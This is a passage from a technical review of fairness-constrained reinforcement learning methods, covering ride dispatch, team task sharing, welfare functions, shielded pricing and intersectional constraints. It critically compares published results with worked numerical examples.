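Jiang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *HCRide*, trained a dispatcher to match passengers with drivers. They used 1.07 million orders and 1,200 vehicles from Shenzhen, and 214,000 orders and 800 vehicles from New York. The orders are real, but waiting times under a new dispatch policy must be simulated.

HCRide's reward combines short waiting times with passenger fairness, using a fixed weight that a designer sets by hand. A learned Lagrange multiplier weights a separate penalty for trips that take drivers to areas they rarely visit. This penalty grows with the distance from the destination to the driver's nearest preferred area.

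The fairness term compares each passenger's wait with a regional benchmark, which is proportional to the number of passengers divided by the number of drivers who prefer to work there. If two regions have 100 passengers each, but 50 drivers prefer the first and 10 prefer the second, the benchmark wait is five times as long in the second. So a region that drivers avoid could have very long waits and still count as fairly served.

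HCRide uses PPO with separate critics for reward and cost. Its closest rival is a Lagrangian version of TRPO, an older method that limits how far each update can move the policy and that PPO approximates more simply. The figures below are percentage improvements in Shenzhen over a dispatcher that minimises waiting at the current moment:

| Improvement in | CPO | Lagrangian TRPO | HCRide |
|---|---|---|---|
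| Average waiting time | 4.5 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Fairness between regions | 7.7 | 8.6 | 13.4 |
| Fairness within regions | 8.5 | 9.8 | 16.7 |
| Trips to areas drivers avoid | 7.8 | 12.7 | 19.5 |

HCRide also led on all four measures in New York. In Shenzhen, the simple dispatcher sent drivers to areas they avoid on 18.2% of trips, above the 15% limit. Rates calculated from the table are about 14.7% for HCRide, 15.9% for Lagrangian TRPO and 16.8% for CPO, so only HCRide met the limit. It was below the limit by about half the reported standard deviation. If that deviation is across runs, perhaps a third of runs would exceed the limit.

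To explain Lagrangian TRPO's weaker result, Jiang and colleagues credit PPO's update with better convergence and suggest that the baseline explores poorly. They also point to HCRide's separate critics and its matching mechanism, in which nearby drivers compete for each order and the policy scores every driver–order pair. These explanations are plausible, but no experiment changes one feature at a time. Both methods learn λ, so the difference in their results is not evidence for or against a learned multiplier.

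The definition of fairness also affected the results. When Jiang and colleagues kept HCRide's learner but rewarded equal waits everywhere, waiting times and driver preferences barely changed, but the improvement in fairness between regions fell from 13.4% to 7.0%, less than Lagrangian TRPO achieved with the regional benchmark. HCRide's dual update, as printed, lowers λ when the policy exceeds the limit, which is presumably a misprint.

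### Dividing work within a team

In team problems, the agents divide work among themselves, and fairness is for the agents rather than for outside recipients. *AdaFair-MARL* simulates three agents with different skills who must resuscitate a patient. They fetch a board, place it under the patient, perform chest compressions, fetch a breathing mask and give rescue breaths, in that order. The agents learn with QMIX, which estimates a value for each agent's actions and combines these into a value for the team.

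The constraint sets a minimum τ for *Jain's index*,

(Σwᵢ)² / (n Σwᵢ²),

where wᵢ is the number of tasks agent i has completed and n is the number of agents. With three agents the index is 1 if all do equal work, 2/3 if two share the work and one is idle, and 1/3 if one does everything. A minimum of 0.55 or 0.65 therefore allows one agent to do nothing. At 0.85, if two agents do equal amounts, the third must do at least 31% as much as each of them.

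A dual update learns λ, which starts at zero and can't exceed 20. The results are averages over five runs:

| Setting | Task success | Final λ | Jain's index | Episodes that met τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 83% | 0 | 0.33 | – |
| Fixed penalty of 10 | 87% | 10 | 0.43 | – |
| Fixed penalty of 30 | 90% | 30 | 0.47 | – |
| τ = 0.55 | 93% | 3.6 | 0.60 | 100% |
| τ = 0.65 | 90% | 5.6 | 0.64 | 100% |
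| τ = 0.75 | 90% | 7.4 | 0.67 | 99% |
| τ = 0.85 | 86% | 20 | 0.93 | 99% |

Taken at face value, these figures show that the strictest setting nearly equalises the work without hurting task success. But some of them can't describe the same episodes. If 99% of episodes had an index of at least 0.75, the average would be at least 0.74, but the table gives 0.67. The index and the constraint's success rate probably come from different measurements, so the claim of near-perfect compliance needs checking.

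The multiplier also behaved strangely at τ = 0.85, staying at its cap in every run although nearly all episodes supposedly met the constraint. This is probably because the constraint counts every step of an episode. After the first completed task, one agent has done all the work, so the index is 1/3 whatever the policy. That is 0.52 below the minimum, whereas a later step with perfectly equal work is only 0.15 above it. It takes at least four such steps to offset the first, even before discounting. Measuring the index only at the end of each episode would avoid the problem.

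With λ stuck at 20, the method was in effect using a fixed penalty by the end of training. Yet fixed penalties of 10 and 30 divided the work far less equally, which the final size of the penalty can't explain. Either the baselines use a different penalty formula, or it helps to raise the penalty gradually from zero while the agents learn the task. A run with the same formula and λ fixed at 20 would distinguish these explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

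### How much must move to restore near-equality?

An index such as Jain's has no natural unit, so a limit of 0.85 is hard to interpret in practice. *Beyond Scalar Welfare* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) proposes the *Minimum Reallocation of Excess* (MRE), a measure in the units of whatever the agents receive.

The designer first chooses a tolerance τ around the average outcome x̄. Agent i's excess is the distance by which its outcome falls outside that band, in either direction:

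eᵢ = max(0, |xᵢ − x̄| − τx̄).

If ē is the average excess, then

MRE = ½ Σ |eᵢ − ē|.

Suppose four agents receive 2, 10, 10 and 18 units, with a tolerance of 10%. The band runs from 9 to 11, the excesses are 7, 0, 0 and 7, and the MRE is 7. Moving 7 units from the last agent to the first would bring all four agents inside the band.

The *Equity-Lagrangian Dual* (ELD) update limits the expected MRE divided by the number of agents. It uses a standard learned multiplier and works with existing multi-agent learners. One strength is that it calculates MRE within each episode before averaging across episodes, so favouring one agent in one episode and another in the next doesn't cancel out.

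The MRE has a serious flaw because it can be zero when an allocation is very unequal. If the four agents receive 0, 0, 20 and 20 units, each is 9 units outside the band, so the MRE is zero. Moving 5 units from an agent with 20 to an agent with 0 raises it to 5, which contradicts Nguyen and colleagues' claim that such a transfer never increases the MRE. With only two agents or groups, both are always equally far from the average, so the MRE is always zero and a limit on it would let the clinic ignore district B forever.

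The flaw arises because the formula treats outcomes above and below the band the same way. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that direction often matters, and suggest separate components for outcomes above and below the average. A simple repair is to add up the excess above the band and the shortfall below it separately, then take the larger total. This is the smallest amount that must move to bring everyone inside the band. It is 7 in the first example and 18 in the second.

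Nguyen and colleagues also describe the measure as aware of identity, meaning that it shows who is treated unequally. The individual excesses do show this, but the constraint uses only their total spread, which stays the same if two agents swap outcomes. The constraint is therefore no stricter when the same agent loses out in every episode than when a different agent loses out each time.

In two cooperative games, ELD produced lower MRE than constraints on other measures did, at a similar total return. This is unsurprising, since ELD was trained on MRE. Because of the flaw in MRE, a lower score also doesn't necessarily mean more equal outcomes. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the dual update can reach a target than that MRE is a good target.

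### The studies side by side

Every result below comes from a simulator. In the third column, "learned" means that a dual update sets the multiplier.

| Method and learner | Problem and groups | Fairness weight | Main result | Likely source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POCAR, PPO | Inspection sites; two communities needing vaccine | Fixed | Matches CPO's fairness with ten sites and trains 2–3 times faster | One-step penalty on actions that widen the gap |
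| ELBERT, PPO | Same, in harder versions | Fixed | Vaccination gap of 0.01 with plain PPO's reward | Gradient that accounts for long-term rates |
| F-PPO, PPO | Same | Fixed, with fixed or scheduled tolerances for swaps | Most equal conditions in both simulators | Swapped actions and a penalty on unequal conditions |
| SCRL, adaptable to different learners | Regions needing medical supplies or pesticide | Learned | Almost no violations of conditional rules, at a high cost in supplies | Handling "or" rules directly |
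| HCRide, PPO | Passengers by region; drivers | Fixed for passengers, learned for drivers | Waiting time down 5.5% in Shenzhen, against 3.8% for Lagrangian TRPO | Unclear: learner, critics and matching all differ |
| AdaFair-MARL, QMIX | Three agents sharing medical tasks | Learned, but at its cap for τ = 0.85 | Jain's index of 0.93 with 86% task success | Unclear: penalty formula or gradual increase in λ |
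| ELD, several multi-agent learners | Agents sharing rewards | Learned | Lower MRE at similar return | Training directly on MRE, a flawed measure |

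## When to use another method

A learned multiplier works best when someone can state fairness as a limit on a long-run measure, for a manageable number of groups, before training begins. If any of these conditions fails, another method may do better.

### When nobody can defend a limit

A health authority may want to treat district B fairly but be unable to explain why B's minimum should be 40% of visits instead of 30% or 50%. It could trace the trade-off curve and pick a point, or drop the minimum and maximise a *welfare function*, which combines the groups' outcomes into one number and gives more weight to gains for groups that have less.

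A common family of welfare functions is called α-fairness. With q for the exponent, because α already stands for SAC's temperature, each group contributes

U(x) = x^(1−q) / (1 − q), or log x if q = 1,

where x is the group's average benefit. At q = 0 the sum is simply the total benefit. As q grows, the worst-off group counts for more, until it is the only one that matters.

In the original clinic, a visit yields 1.0 units of benefit in A and 0.6 in B. Suppose the yield in B later drops to 0.3. B's share of visits then changes as follows:

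| Rule | B's share at a yield of 0.6 | B's share at a yield of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 40% for B | 40% | 40% |
| q = 0.56 | 40% | 28% |
| q = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| q = 2 | 56% | 65% |
| Only the worst-off district counts | 62.5% | 77% |

The 40% minimum and the welfare function with q = 0.56 lead to the same policy at first. When B becomes harder to help, the minimum keeps B's share at 40% and the multiplier rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The welfare function cuts B's share to 28%, but with q above 1 it would raise it. Choosing q is therefore as much a value judgement as choosing a limit, and its effects are harder to predict.

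*Bringing Fairness to Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Network Utility Optimization* (Chen, Wang and Lan, 2021) trains an actor-critic method on such functions by multiplying each recipient's reward by U′(x̄) = 1/x̄^q, where x̄ is that recipient's average reward so far. If the clinic splits its visits equally at q = 1, the averages are 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. A visit to either is then worth 2 (1.0/0.5 for A and 0.6/0.3 for B), so the clinic has no reason to change. If B falls behind, its average drops and its weight rises. The running averages adjust the weights as a multiplier would, but without a limit.

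The method makes sense because the slope of the total welfare is the sum, over recipients, of the slope of each recipient's x times U′(x). The published convergence proof instead equates the average reweighted reward with the sum of xU′(x). At q = 1 this sum equals the number of recipients under any policy, so the proof doesn't cover the case that most of the experiments use.

In a simulated wireless network with four users, the method reached the best possible welfare within 10,000 steps at q = 1, while a learner that maximised total speed left some users with nothing. The evidence from a second test, on sharing bandwidth between five video viewers, is weaker. A viewer's reward should equal 2 minus the share of time lost to stalling, but in the detailed results for the faster connection, the new method's rewards are 0.12 higher than that. The other methods' rewards match. If the stalling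 figures are correct, a simple rule that shares bandwidth in proportion to video quality did better than the new method. Chen and colleagues leave learning from stored experience to future work, so using the method with SAC would require adapting it to recompute the weights for old records.

The *generalised Gini function* is another popular choice. It sorts outcomes from worst to best and takes a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the worst. With two districts, a small change in the weights can shift the allocation abruptly. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a visit to B adds 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and a visit to A adds 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.40, so B gets no visits. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, B gets 62.5% of visits and the benefits are equal. Except at an exact tie, no pair of weights produces an allocation between these two.

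When recipients are identical, the problem is much easier and needs no fairness multiplier. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues, 2024) proves that maximising the generalised Gini function is then equivalent to maximising the total over policies that ignore recipients' identities. Shuffling the recipients at random gives each of them the same expected outcome, and no other division of the same total scores higher. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) extends this to other welfare functions and to systems with a central operator, such as a taxi platform that sets prices while its drivers move around New York. Its neural network decides only how many recipients get each action, and a random rule selects which ones. These results concern expected outcomes,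 so a single run can still be very unequal, and they don't apply to districts with different needs.

A limit has two advantages over a welfare function. Anyone can count visits and check whether B got 40%, but residents can't tell whether the clinic used q = 0.56. The allocation under a welfare function can also depend heavily on what counts as zero benefit. If the authority also counts one unit of daily benefit that each district already gets from other services, B's share at q = 1 drops from 50% to 17%, while a 40% minimum stays at 40%. If the authority can agree on even a rough minimum, it is probably better to use one.

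### When every decision must obey the rule

A multiplier controls an average, so slack in a later period can offset a large violation in an earlier one. Some rules don't allow this. For example, in *Fairness-Constrained Dynamic Pricing via Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiao, Wood and colleagues, 2026), a firm sells a perishable product to several groups of customers and must keep the groups' prices within a fixed distance of each other in every period.

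The Shield-SAC method puts a filter called a *shield* between the policy and the market. SAC proposes a price for each group. If the prices are too far apart, the shield replaces them with the nearest set within the allowed gap. With a maximum gap of 2, proposed prices of 9 and 4 become 7.5 and 5.5. The shield also runs during training, so customers never see prices that exceed the gap. The program stores SAC's original proposal along with the revenue from the corrected prices, so SAC learns which proposals work well after correction.

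The table shows average revenue in two simulated markets. Only the learned multiplier broke the rule. In the settings shown, it did so only with two groups. With a maximum gap of 3, which is not shown, it also broke the rule with five groups, in 88% of periods.

| Market and maximum gap | Exact optimum | Fixed penalty | Learned multiplier | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 2 | 159.0 | 148.5 | 162.4 (broke the rule in 62% of periods) | 156.0 |
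| Two groups, 1 | 151.3 | 146.1 | 149.1 (8%) | 149.7 |
| Five groups, 2 | – | 417.2 | 437.3 | 472.3 |
| Five groups, 1 | – | 416.6 | 431.8 | 441.3 |

The comparison is biased against the multiplier method. As printed, the dual update adds only positive violations, so λ can rise but never fall. The penalty also applies to the whole price gap, including the part the rule allows. Both features push prices too close together, which would explain the low revenue in the five-group rows. A corrected version might earn more revenue, but it still couldn't guarantee that every decision obeys the rule.

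The shield does not correct a badly chosen rule. The demand curves for the two-group market imply that, without a rule, the firm would charge the first group about 6.5 and the second about 2.0, and half of the second group would buy. With a maximum gap of 1, the best prices are about 6.2 and 5.2, so the first group saves very little and only about 4% of the second group would buy.

Shields also don't suit long-run gaps, because a shield needs a rule that determines which actions are allowed at each step. A single visit to district A neither meets nor breaks a rule that district B must get at least 40% of a year's visits. A designer could add a count of past visits to the state and block any visit that would take B's running share below 40%, but this would forbid visiting A on the first day, and if snow closed the road to B that day, the clinic couldn't go anywhere. Gaps in wealth are even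 harder to handle, because a lender can't know how a loan will turn out before approving it. Qiao and colleagues accept that long-term averages need another mechanism.

The two methods work well together. A shield can enforce the rule for each decision while a multiplier handles a long-run requirement, such as a minimum share of purchases for the second group. The designer only has to check that some policy can satisfy both.

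### When there are too many groups to list

Treating each district and each age group fairly doesn't guarantee fairness to their combinations. Suppose younger and older people in the two districts form four equally large groups, and the clinic serves only younger people in district A and older people in district B. Each district and each age group gets half of the service, but two of the four combinations get nothing. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and limiting the gap between every pair would take more than a million multipliers.

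Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, set a minimum for each group instead and treat the problem as a game. A *learner* chooses policies, and a *regulator* chooses multipliers whose sum can't exceed a cap C. In their algorithm FairFictRL, each round has two parts:

1. The learner finds the best policy for the average of the regulator's past multipliers.
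2. The regulator finds the group that falls furthest below its minimum under the average of the learner's past policies, and puts the whole of C on that group. If every group meets its minimum, it sets all multipliers to zero.

The average of the regulator's choices is an ordinary vector of multipliers. With C = 25, a group that was worst off in 30 of 100 rounds has a multiplier of 7.5. Unlike with the usual dual update, the program doesn't have to store and adjust a number for every group. After 100 rounds, at most 100 multipliers are above zero, even if there are a million groups. However, the program needs an efficient way to search for the worst-off group, which the theory assumes is available.

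FairFictRL is guaranteed to converge only in the limit, and in the worst case it can be extremely slow. Eaton and colleagues also give algorithms with better guarantees, including one for groups defined by combinations of characteristics, but didn't test them. All the algorithms produce a mixture of policies, which may be fair only on average. To prevent this, Eaton and colleagues suggest counting only violations, so that a policy that is generous to a group can't offset one that neglects it.

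A group's reward is a total, so a single minimum for all groups would require the same total for a village of 50 people as for a city. An empty group, such as a combination that nobody belongs to, could not meet any positive minimum. The method allows a different minimum for each group, and in practice the designer would have to scale these by group size.

In the experiment, an agent moved through a network of locations and earned 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 per step, depending on which of three groups the location belonged to. Without a constraint, the best policy was to go to a location in the richest group and stay there. FairFictRL had to give each group an average of at least 0.04 per step, and it did so within a few rounds. Meeting that minimum requires spending at least 40% of the time in the poorest group and 20% in the middle one, so the total can't exceed 0.20 per step, compared with 0.30 without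 the constraint. However, the three groups didn't overlap, so three ordinary multipliers could have solved the problem. The algorithm worked on this small case, but the experiment didn't test it on the thousands of overlapping groups it was designed for.

Ordinary multipliers are simpler for five or even fifty groups, and they produce a single policy. The game is worth using only when the designer can't list the groups, and even then it is more a way of choosing multipliers than an alternative to them.

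### When the policy already exists or preferences change

An agency may have a policy that works well but ignores fairness, and no budget to train a new one. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, leave the old policy unchanged and adjust its action probabilities when it is used. They train only a small critic, called QFair, on records of the old policy with some random actions mixed in. The critic predicts how much each action will add to a generalised Gini function. Its input must include what each group has received so far, because the best action depends on those totals. For example, if two groups have 10 and 2 units, the next unit should go to the group with 2.

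For policies that output probabilities, the adjusted policy is proportional to

π(a|s) × exp(k × fairness score of a),

where the user sets the strength k. The program first rescales the scores to have a mean of zero and a variance of one across the available actions. Suppose the old policy visits B 10% of the time and the critic favours B. At k = 1 the new probability is 45%, and at k = 2 it is 86%. With only two actions, the rescaled scores are always 1 and −1, so the correction is equally strong whether B is slightly behind or far behind.

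Siddique and colleagues' theory is inconsistent. They say they want to maximise the welfare of the average outcomes, but the critic learns the average welfare of individual runs. The coin-tossing clinic would count as fair by the first measure, but it scores low on the second. The second is the better target for anyone who cares about what happens in a single run.

In a simulation with two endangered species, the adjusted policies protected the rarer one better than the original policies did. The results were less encouraging in a farming task with four crops, where fairness meant harvesting all of them:

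| Policy | Total reward | Worst-off crop | Best-off crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PPO | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| PPO adjusted in use | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| PPO retrained for fairness | 483 | 52 | 203 |

The adjustment made the crops slightly more equal overall but did almost nothing for the worst-off one. The method is prone to this because its critic predicts what will happen if the old policy takes over after the next action. If reaching a distant crop takes several steps that the old policy wouldn't take, the first step looks useless because the old policy would then turn back. But retraining isn't always better. With another learning algorithm, A2C, the worst-off crop still got nothing after retraining. The adjusted PPO policy also got more total reward than the original, which had trained on total reward alone, so the original was some way from its optimum.

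If the agency can train a new system but expects its priorities to change, it can keep separate estimates of utility and fairness. Kumar and Yeoh (2026), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-agent Systems with Distributed-Evaluation, Centralized-Allocation*, call their framework DECAF. For each person and each option, the program estimates a utility U and a fairness effect F. A central allocator then chooses the options that maximise the sum of

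(1 − β)U + βF

without exceeding the available resources. Fairness is usually the reduction in the variance of what people have received.

The weight β is equivalent to a multiplier λ = β/(1 − β), since only this ratio affects the choice. Separate critics in SAC have the same structure, but SAC's actor has to learn a new response when λ changes. DECAF has no actor, and its allocator computes the choice directly from the estimates, so a new β takes effect at once. The estimates are still based on future choices made with the β from training, so they become less reliable as β moves away from that value. An earlier version of the paper, *DECAF* (2025), tested this in a simulation where agents that collect resources become better at collecting more. Three trained models were enough to reproduce nearly the whole trade-off curve.

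The same version compares DECAF with two earlier fairness methods on five small tasks. In one task, four agents had to take turns at a single job. DECAF with separate estimates achieved a total reward of 88.6 with a variance of 13, while one earlier method achieved 94.9 with a variance of 1,683. The other had a variance of zero because no agent ever did the job, which is the usual problem with measuring only the gaps between agents. Kumar and Yeoh had to adapt both earlier methods to work with a central allocator, which may have weakened them, and they didn't include a method with a learned multiplier.

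DECAF also requires the user to choose β, and the right value varies widely between tasks. Using the same selection rule for every task, Kumar and Yeoh got β = 0.2 (λ = 0.25) for the shared job and β = 0.999 (λ = 999) for a task in which five agents competed for one resource. A dual update is designed to find the weight that corresponds to a stated goal.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' policy, which takes λ as an input, can also handle changing limits. If the authority raises B's minimum from 40% to 45%, the dual update finds the new λ while the policy is running, without retraining, as long as the policy has trained on values in that range. This policy is probably the better choice when the new preference is expressed as a limit. DECAF suits users who would rather move a slider and look at the results. Adjusting a finished policy makes most sense as a temporary measure. If the agency has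 a limit in mind, a dual update could also set the strength k of that adjustment.

### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A clear limit on a long-run measure, with few groups | Learned multiplier | Can oscillate or get stuck |
| No limit that anyone can defend | Welfare function, or a limit chosen from the trade-off curve | Outsiders can't easily check a welfare function |
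| Identical recipients | Maximise the total and pick recipients at random | One run can still be very unequal |
| A rule for every single decision | Shield, with a multiplier for any long-run rule | A bad rule does harm every time |
| Too many overlapping groups to list | Game between a learner and a regulator | Produces a mixture of policies; tested only on three groups |
| A finished policy that nobody can retrain | Adjust its probabilities in use | Can't add skills that the policy lacks |
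| A limit that will change | Policy trained on many values of λ | Has to keep measuring fairness in use |
| Priorities that will change, with no fixed limit | Separate utility and fairness estimates | Someone has to choose β by trial |
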